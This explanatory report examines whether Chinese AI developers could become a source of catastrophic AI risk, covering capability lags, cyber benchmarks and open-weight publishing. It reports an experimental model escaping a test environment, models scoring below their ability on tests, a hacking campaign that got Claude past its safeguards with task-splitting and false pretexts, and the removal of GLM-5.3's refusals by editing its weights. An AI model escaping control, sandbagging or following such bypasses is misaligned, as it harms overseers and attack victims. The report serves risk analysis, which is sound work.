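# Could China become a source of catastrophic AI risk? Chinese developers, state incentives and the comparison with other countries

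## What would it mean for China to be the source of an AI catastrophe?

Companies in China and the United States build most of the world's strongest general-purpose AI models. These computer programs learn from huge amounts of data and can then write text and code, answer scientific questions or carry out work on a computer. Some researchers and governments worry that such a model could one day help cause a catastrophe, for instance by guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Whether that model might come from China depends on what Chinese companies can build and on their deployment incentives, meaning what a developer gains or loses by putting a model to use sooner, later or more widely. American and European developers have deployment incentives too, and it is hard to judge how dangerous China's AI industry is without comparing it with theirs.

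### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm as severe as mass death or lasting damage to a society's basic functions, such as its supply of food, power or medical care. Lawmakers have set very different thresholds. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly adds that the harm must arise from a single incident. Congress set a far higher threshold in the U.S. Code, which defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

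A cyberattack that destroyed $1.2 billion of property and killed nobody would meet the Californian test but fall far short of the federal one. It would probably not count as mass death or lasting damage either. People who agree on all the facts about a Chinese model can therefore reach different conclusions about whether it poses a catastrophic risk, because they are using different definitions.

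### Three routes

Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to do harm. The usual examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel that included a Chinese nominee, found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train some of them into the model and add others around it, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. It remains unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds back would-be attackers.

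Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The system needs the ability to undermine human control, for example by hiding what it does or copying itself to new computers. It needs a tendency to use that ability, either because someone instructed it to or because training left it with goals its makers did not intend. And people must have deployed it where it can do damage. A system with access to cloud computing and permission to run code has many more opportunities to do so than a customer-service chatbot.

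Experts disagree sharply about this route. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that existing systems could not yet cause such a loss of control. In the summer of 2026, an experimental model from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Hall, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, *Scientific American*, September 2026). The harm was far from catastrophic, but the incident made the worry less hypothetical.

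The remaining route is reckless use by a state or its military. A government that sets out to kill large numbers of people with AI is engaged in misuse, whereas a reckless one accepts a chance of disaster in pursuit of a more limited goal, such as a faster air defence or a foothold in an enemy's power grid. An army might let an AI system interpret missile warnings and act on a false alarm. According to Bengio and colleagues, current techniques lower the failure rates of AI systems, but not enough for many high-stakes settings. An enemy can also deliberately cause failures by planting instructions in a website or database that the system reads and follows.

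Chinese government bodies have also raised concerns about misuse and loss of control. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, released a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's drafters warned that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI and that freely available models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The drafters also proposed "circuit breakers" for systems that escape human control.

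### Models, weights and deployment

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so it matters a great deal who holds them.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. California uses a fixed proxy, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives as more than 10^26 computational operations in training, including later modifications. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a "harness", software that lets it run code, open files or browse the web. The same model can therefore be fairly safe in a chat window and much less safe with a harness.

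The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and change it. People often loosely call these open-weight models "open source", although their developers seldom publish the training data and code as well. Some users of closed models get only a chat application, others can build the model into their own software, and a few developers let customers retrain a copy that stays on the developer's computers.

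The difference between open and closed models matters most after something goes wrong. The developer of a closed model can ban a user or tighten a filter. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall every copy, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards by training the model further on harmful examples. Openness also has benefits, which Bengio and colleagues describe. Researchers can inspect the model for flaws, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and speakers of small languages can adapt a system they could not have afforded to train.

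Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside the company, through an online service or by publishing its weights. Internal use counts because a model can do harm before any customer uses it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Before deployment, a developer may run dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could give serious help with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some developers also have a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. Twelve companies worldwide published or updated one in 2025. A red line is a level of risk that a developer or government says must not be crossed.

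### The main Chinese developers

Eight companies account for most of the Chinese models that foreigners are likely to meet.

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. In August 2025 a Qwen model ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking.
- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests.
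- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has its roots in Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao, the name of both a chatbot and the models beneath it.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes language and video models as well as consumer applications.
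- Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, makes the Ernie models.

Chinese models are used well beyond China. Hall cites a Mozilla count for August 2026, in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight. The count is weak evidence about total use, because it covers only one marketplace and leaves out everyone who goes straight to ChatGPT or Doubao. It does show that many developers with a free choice pick Chinese models.

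### Four meanings of "source"

When people say that an AI catastrophe might come from China, they could mean that someone built the model there, that a Chinese organisation released it, that Chinese users did the damage with it, or that the harm occurred there. Any of these can be true without the others.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage operation against roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published that November, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002.

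The operators had built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. A human chose the target. Claude then mapped the network, searched for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, which in one example took one to four hours. A human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but it confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often reported stolen passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, which hindered the operators.

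Anthropic, an American company, built the model and ran the service. If Anthropic is right, the users worked for the Chinese state, and the victims were in several countries. Anthropic did not explain in the report how it had traced the users to the Chinese state, so the attribution rests on the company's word. Even if the attribution is correct, better safety practices at Alibaba or DeepSeek would not have prevented the attack.

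Chinese models can also help in responding to an incident caused by an American product, as happened after the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked the analysis of some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

The person who releases a model may also not be the one who built it. A programmer in a third country might download Chinese weights, remove the safeguards and publish the result under another name, with all the original's flaws. Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question who should be held responsible for harm from a model that someone else has modified.

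Chinese companies and regulators have the most influence over what people build in China and who releases it, so Chinese deployment incentives matter most in those two senses of "source". The Chinese state's own use of AI is a partly separate problem. If Anthropic is right that GTG-1002, a group that used its Claude model for hacking, was sponsored by the Chinese state, then the state's hackers don't need a Chinese model.

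### Splitting the risk into three factors

The risk from a single model is the product of three probabilities:

risk = P(it is dangerously capable) × P(it leaves its developer's control, given that) × P(catastrophic harm, given both)

Dangerous-capability tests are imperfect evidence about the first probability, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and can score below their actual ability.

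A model leaves its developer's control when the developer can no longer stop or correct what it does or how it is used. This happens as soon as the developer publishes the weights. Thieves could also steal the weights of a closed model, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case by December 2025. A government could commandeer a model, or a model could in principle copy itself elsewhere. The GTG-1002 operation is a borderline case. The weights never left Anthropic and the company could ban accounts, but it needed ten days to map the whole operation.

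The chance of catastrophic harm then depends on who gets the model and what defences they face, such as DNA order screening, patched software and vaccine stockpiles.

The numbers in this table are invented. They illustrate the arithmetic and estimate nothing about any real company or country.

| | Dangerously capable | Leaves developer's control | Catastrophic harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that guards its model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
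| Follower that publishes weights | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.0036 |
| Same follower, after others build defences | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0009 |

The follower's model is less than half as likely to be dangerous as the leader's, yet it carries 3.6 times the risk because its developer gives it away. The capability lag can reverse this order. This lag is the time between the first model anywhere to reach some level of capability and the first from a given country or group to do so. During the lag, defenders can use the leader's model to find and repair weaknesses that the follower's model would later expose. If that work cuts the chance of harm from 0.02 to 0.005, the follower becomes slightly safer than the leader. If it only halves the chance, the follower's risk is 0.0018, still nearly twice the leader's. The leader's advantage also depends on its security. If poor security raises the chance that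 its model gets out from 0.1 to 0.36, its risk equals that of the follower without the extra defences.

The multiplication leaves out the other models available. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, one more release gives an attacker little that is new. Researchers call the risk that a release adds its marginal risk. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions can compound. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds little, while the total risk keeps rising.

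In China's case, the chance that a model is dangerously capable depends on how far Chinese developers trail the American leaders, and in which skills. Whether it leaves their control depends largely on whether they publish it, and so on why the companies publish models and what they test beforehand. It also depends on whether their systems have escaped their operators' control, what Chinese law requires and what the country's leaders want from AI. The chance of harm then depends on how well defenders use the time the lag gives them. The same calculation applies to American and European developers, though they face different pressures. Rivalry between the two sides could change every factor at once, for example by shortening the lag or by tempting a leading developer to guard its model less.

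## How close are Chinese models to dangerous capabilities?

By the summer of 2026, the best Chinese models could attack computer systems about as well as the best American models from four to seven months earlier. Public evidence on dangerous capabilities is best for hacking. It is much more limited for biological and chemical weapons, where some of it covers which questions the models will answer rather than whether the answers would help anyone.

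### Measuring the lag

To measure a capability lag, testers give the same tasks to a Chinese model and to older American ones. They find the American model with the closest score and count the months between the two releases. The result depends heavily on which tasks they choose.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate for cyber skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks were within reach of a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually need someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

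The institute also had the models attack simulated company networks on their own. One network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old American model that was not at the frontier. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks and because a model may stall from losing track of a long task rather than from a lack of hacking skill.

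AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months across both kinds of test. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, combines several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. On the scale in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model has a 50 percent chance, the stronger one has about a 91 percent chance. In an earlier evaluation from May, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

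| Model | Skills tested | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | about 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | about 6 months | CAISI |

Both governments' testers found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. But the same DeepSeek model is five months behind on one measure and eight on another, so a single figure for "China's lag" hides this variation. The areas where Chinese models lag most also change over time. When CAISI tested older DeepSeek models in 2025, the American lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks and small in science questions, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*.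 GLM-5.2's lag is shortest in cyber tasks.

AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because its staff made no special effort to get the best out of them. It would not predict whether open-weight models could repeat the large jump in hacking skill that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026, but an early answer came a few weeks later.

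### The tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and advertised its hacking skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments and planned to give access only to selected security partners at first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists the company's own scores. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It was well behind on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, with 54.4 percent against 78.0.

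Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking skills. The first test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. A model receives a flawed version of the engine and has to produce an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

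*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, at ten attempts per flaw, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. It also gives results for a second benchmark, developed internally by Anthropic, in which GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Mythos Preview managed 6 percent, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash managed none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The six-exploit difference on ExploitBench could easily be chance. The second benchmark produced too few successes to rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, and even four successes against none is fairly weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better than Kimi K3.

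Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 directly. In one session, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. In another, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws. That took 20 minutes of a person's time and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. The researchers reported the new flaws to the software's maintainer.

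The browser session is in some ways better evidence than the benchmarks, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. But the people involved worked for a leading AI company and knew how to direct such a model, so the session is weak evidence of what a novice could do. A few successful sessions also don't show how often the model would fail.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked against the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers also altered the published weights to suppress refusals. Kumari reports that this cut the refusal rate from above 90 percent to about 3 and 2 percent on two of three sets of harmful requests, with little loss of general scientific ability.

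Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware also notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and calling for regulation at the time. But others reached similar results. On 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic published, CAISI released an assessment that, according to Kumari, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but Z.ai's own figures support a similar conclusion. Z.ai claimed 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 percent CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI may have run the benchmark differently.

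Irregular, a private company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten attacks.

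In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, sometimes by supplying the first clue and sometimes only by supporting what the model had already worked out. The model often reproduced remembered code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Memory could inflate scores on any benchmark built from public software, including ExploitBench. But Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so it is unclear whether this inflates GLM-5.3's scores more than those of its American rivals.

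Z.ai presented the same skills as useful for defence. Alongside the August announcement, the company opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, eWeek reports. Beijing has responded to American criticism more broadly. On 10 September the commerce ministry rejected US accusations against Chinese AI firms, which Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) calls groundless. Four days later the foreign ministry objected to a call by Anthropic's chief executive for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Both statements predate Anthropic's tests, so they don't address the results.

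### Attacks on real targets

In October 2026 researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries (mentioned briefly in Ding and Anderson, *Business Standard*, November). The number of countries is a poor measure of harm. Judging the harm would require knowing how many attacks succeeded and whether the hackers could have carried them out without the model.

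The case does suggest that attackers don't insist on the most capable model. DeepSeek's recent models trailed both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in the tests above, but they are extremely cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. An attacker may accept a weaker model if it allows about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

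Other researchers doubt that AI has changed much for most criminals so far. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), one said that much of the AI-generated malware seen in real attacks wasn't very good, and that attackers weren't yet skilled enough with AI to do what they wanted with it. He was speaking in June, before GLM-5.3 came out.

### Biology and chemistry

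Someone trying to make a biological weapon could ask a model for dangerous knowledge, a laboratory plan or help with a failed experiment. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that frontier models had overtaken PhD-level experts at legitimate versions of these tasks: answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. It also put open-weight models four to eight months behind the frontier in general. If that lag also holds for laboratory skills, which is a guess, Chinese models would have passed the experts by mid-2026.

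CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 included a set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 gave full answers more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models, and its answers were more detailed than those of the American models. CAISI scored willingness and detail but did not check accuracy, so a model that gave detailed but useless instructions would score just as badly as one that gave correct ones. The result is evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards, but it provides almost no evidence about how much the model could help someone cause biological harm.

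The nearest evidence of ability in that assessment comes from ordinary science tests. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 73.5, while three leading American models scored between 79 and 83. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the two Chinese models scored 91.4 and 90.4 percent, against 90.9 to 95.5 for the Americans, though scores that close to the maximum can hide real differences. These results show no sign of a large Chinese deficit in scientific knowledge, and it would be unwise to rely on one. They don't show whether a model that does well in exams could guide an untrained person through months of laboratory work.

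Chinese researchers have studied dangerous abilities too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, published results for 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
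- AI research without human control
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines
- collusion between AI agents

The laboratory sorted models into three zones. Models in the green zone are fit for routine use with monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger protections and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment.

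None of the models crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception, both relevant to loss of control. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and said a firmer judgement would need a more detailed study of how an attacker might use the models.

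These results are now largely out of date. The newest Chinese models in the study were versions of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and just over a year later GLM-5.3 was building working browser exploits. The laboratory did notice that newer models scored worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to do real harm, and that their biological abilities would soon follow.

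### What sets the lag

The usual explanation for why Chinese developers trail is that they have less computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated as of October 2026 that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. More computing power generally produces a more capable model, and it also lets a company run more experiments and serve more customers. Chinese developers have trouble getting enough of it because American export controls restrict their access to the most advanced AI chips. Some are also constrained by money. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, although investors valued the company at about $65 billion by July 2026.

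But GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can gain without training a new model from scratch. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that all the improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows the initial run on huge amounts of data and can include practice at particular tasks. British and American testers had measured GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench. Two months after that model's release, Z.ai claimed 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. Even if Z.ai's figure is somewhat generous, this is a big jump, and a limit on the size of initial training runs would not have prevented it.

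Skilled people matter too, but their contribution is harder to measure. Tencent's Yao used to work at OpenAI. When researchers like him move between the two countries, they take some of their know-how with them, and chip restrictions don't affect this.

The most contested explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*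 (2026).

If distillation explains most of China's progress, Chinese models should stay behind American ones, because developers can't copy a model until they have access to it. They will also learn little about hacking from a model that refuses to demonstrate it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak cyber results of Moonshot's model. GLM-5.3 fits this explanation less well. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, so Z.ai would have found it hard to copy, and the company says its model learned through practice. Z.ai could still have distilled other American models for other skills. Outsiders can't tell how much distillation has narrowed the gap, and the American and Chinese governments each have reasons to favour a particular answer.

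The lag can also be deliberate. By November 2026, several Chinese companies had begun removing offensive cyber skills from new models before release. A poor score on a cyber test is therefore weaker evidence now that the developer couldn't have built a more capable model.

### Four months for defenders

The lag matters for safety mainly because defenders can use the time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found it a clear step up from earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which drew on about fifteen benchmarks, also judged it a major advance in building exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Judging by ExploitBench, where the two models did about equally well, defenders had 140 days from the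 announcement of Mythos Preview before anyone could download a model with similar skills.

Defenders did use some of that time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. But once a flaw is found, someone has to write a repair, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that finding a flaw took one month, repairing it took another, and most users took three more to install the update. With a four-month lag, GLM-5.3 would have arrived while many of those users were still exposed. They would include hospitals and small firms that update slowly, and anyone who depends on software outside the programme.

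### Does it matter who is ahead?

One could argue that the lag is a distraction, because a model is dangerous once it can do a certain amount of damage, however far ahead the leaders are. A person whose hospital loses its computers doesn't care whether the attackers used the best model in the world or the fifth best.

British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the frontier. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly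 defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

An attacker can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, seven attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 22 give about a 90 percent chance. But the 10 percent figure comes from only one success in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be under 1 percent or over 40 percent. Real attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because a defender who notices the first attack can block the next. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path to the goal. The result therefore shows that a model far behind the leaders can already do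 some harm, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

The lag still matters wherever defenders can use the time to make repairs, but the effect of a release also depends on which other models are already available. Four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones before Kimi K3 did, including one that succeeded in six of ten attempts and another in seven, so Kimi K3 added little to what AI could do in principle. Releasing its weights did make that ability available to people whom a closed model's developer might have banned.

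The argument for looking at absolute capability is much stronger in biology. A software company can sometimes send out a repair within days, but a vaccine against a new disease has to be developed, manufactured and given to millions of people, so four months' warning would help far less. A Chinese model that could guide a novice to a biological weapon would be dangerous even if an American model had been able to do so first. The lack of good public evidence on Chinese models' biological abilities is therefore more worrying than GLM-5.3's well-documented progress in hacking.

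## Why do Chinese companies publish their models, and what follows when they do?

Chinese companies publish their models mainly because it is good business when they are behind their rivals and short of chips. The practice is therefore less stable than it looks, because a company has less reason to continue once it catches up with the leaders or can serve enough paying customers on its own machines.

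### The business case for a company that is behind

Suppose a start-up in Beijing has trained a model about as good as the best American models of six months ago. It could keep the weights private and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. But every answer uses computing power, which Chinese developers are short of, so the start-up could serve only as many customers as its servers can handle. If it publishes the weights instead, users can run the model on their own machines or on rented ones, and the start-up pays nothing for the computing power they use.

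Publishing also helps Chinese developers reach users who don't trust them with their data. A German carmaker may not want to send confidential designs to a server in China, but it can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. Pierre Baque runs Neural Concept, which makes AI design software for manufacturers. He told Nikkei Asia, in an article that KrASIA republished in August 2026, that many manufacturers in Europe and the United States use Chinese open-weight models because they don't want to send critical data to Anthropic or OpenAI.

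Free weights also attract outside developers. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn 2026) reports that more than 290,000 developers had worked with Alibaba's Qwen weights by early 2026 and had built 113,000 variations on them. Some of these developers find new uses for the model, and some later become customers. Outside use can also bring publicity that a little-known start-up would struggle to buy. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that the American company Cursor, which makes a coding tool, confirmed in March 2026 that it had built one of its models partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

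Publishing a model also lowers the price of using it. Any cloud company that the licence allows can run the model and sell access to it, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. A follower loses little from this, because few customers would have paid much for its second-best model anyway, but the leaders have far more to lose. Thorbecke argues that free Chinese models weaken the advantage that American companies hoped to gain by spending vast sums on computing power.

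A simple inequality describes the choice. Publishing pays if

N × s × m > L

where N is the number of extra users the model gains by being free, s is the share of them who later buy something from the company, m is the profit on each buyer, and L is the profit the company gives up from customers who would have paid for access. As an invented example, take 500,000 extra users, of whom 1 percent later spend enough to yield $2,000 each. That makes $10 million. A start-up whose few servers could earn only $6 million from selling access should publish. If a better model and more chips raise L to $60 million, it should keep the weights private.

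This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital, the developer loses nothing unless customers, courts or regulators penalize it.

### How the companies hope to earn money

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its DigiChina project, compares four Chinese developers. All four give models away in the hope of selling something else, but what they sell differs.

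Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, so it can give companies a free model and then rent them the computers to run it. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for its main language model, and Meinhardt and colleagues think such decisions may bring the company cloud customers from across Southeast Asia.

DeepSeek and Z.ai don't own large clouds. They work with clients who run the models elsewhere, and DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. At least 72 local government agencies had adopted localised versions of its models by March 2025. This wide adoption is weak evidence of income, because the licence for DeepSeek's R1 lets anyone use the model without paying.

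Moonshot has kept publishing its models while tightening its licence terms. The licence for Kimi K2, from July 2025, required very large commercial users to credit the model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026 under a stricter licence. A company that sells the model to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must first reach an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot seems to want the publicity of an open release without letting big cloud companies take all the revenue.

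Meinhardt and colleagues found that releasing models openly had attracted users, but they could not say whether it would make money. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of American developers with 15.8 percent. In September 2025, 63 percent of new adapted models on the platform were based on Chinese models. But a downloaded model may be used for years or never, and nobody has a full count of what people run on their own machines.

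### How much is the state's doing?

The Chinese government has promoted open technology since at least its 2017 AI development plan. It presents openness to other countries as a fairer alternative to American export controls and closed models, and President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in July 2026. This support does not by itself show that companies publish their models because Beijing tells them to.

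The history of DeepSeek makes that unlikely. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that the company succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a high-level symposium only after its V3 model had attracted attention. They found that the state has mostly helped indirectly, by educating engineers, funding research and helping to build computing centres, though some local governments now offer money to projects that work with open-source communities. Z.ai has closer ties to the state, since state bodies are among its investors.

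Baidu's behaviour also suggests that competition drives publication more than official policy does. It kept its best models closed for years, while its chief executive publicly praised that approach, and then published its Ernie 4.5 weights in June 2025. Official policy had favoured openness throughout, but by then Baidu had to compete with good models that were free.

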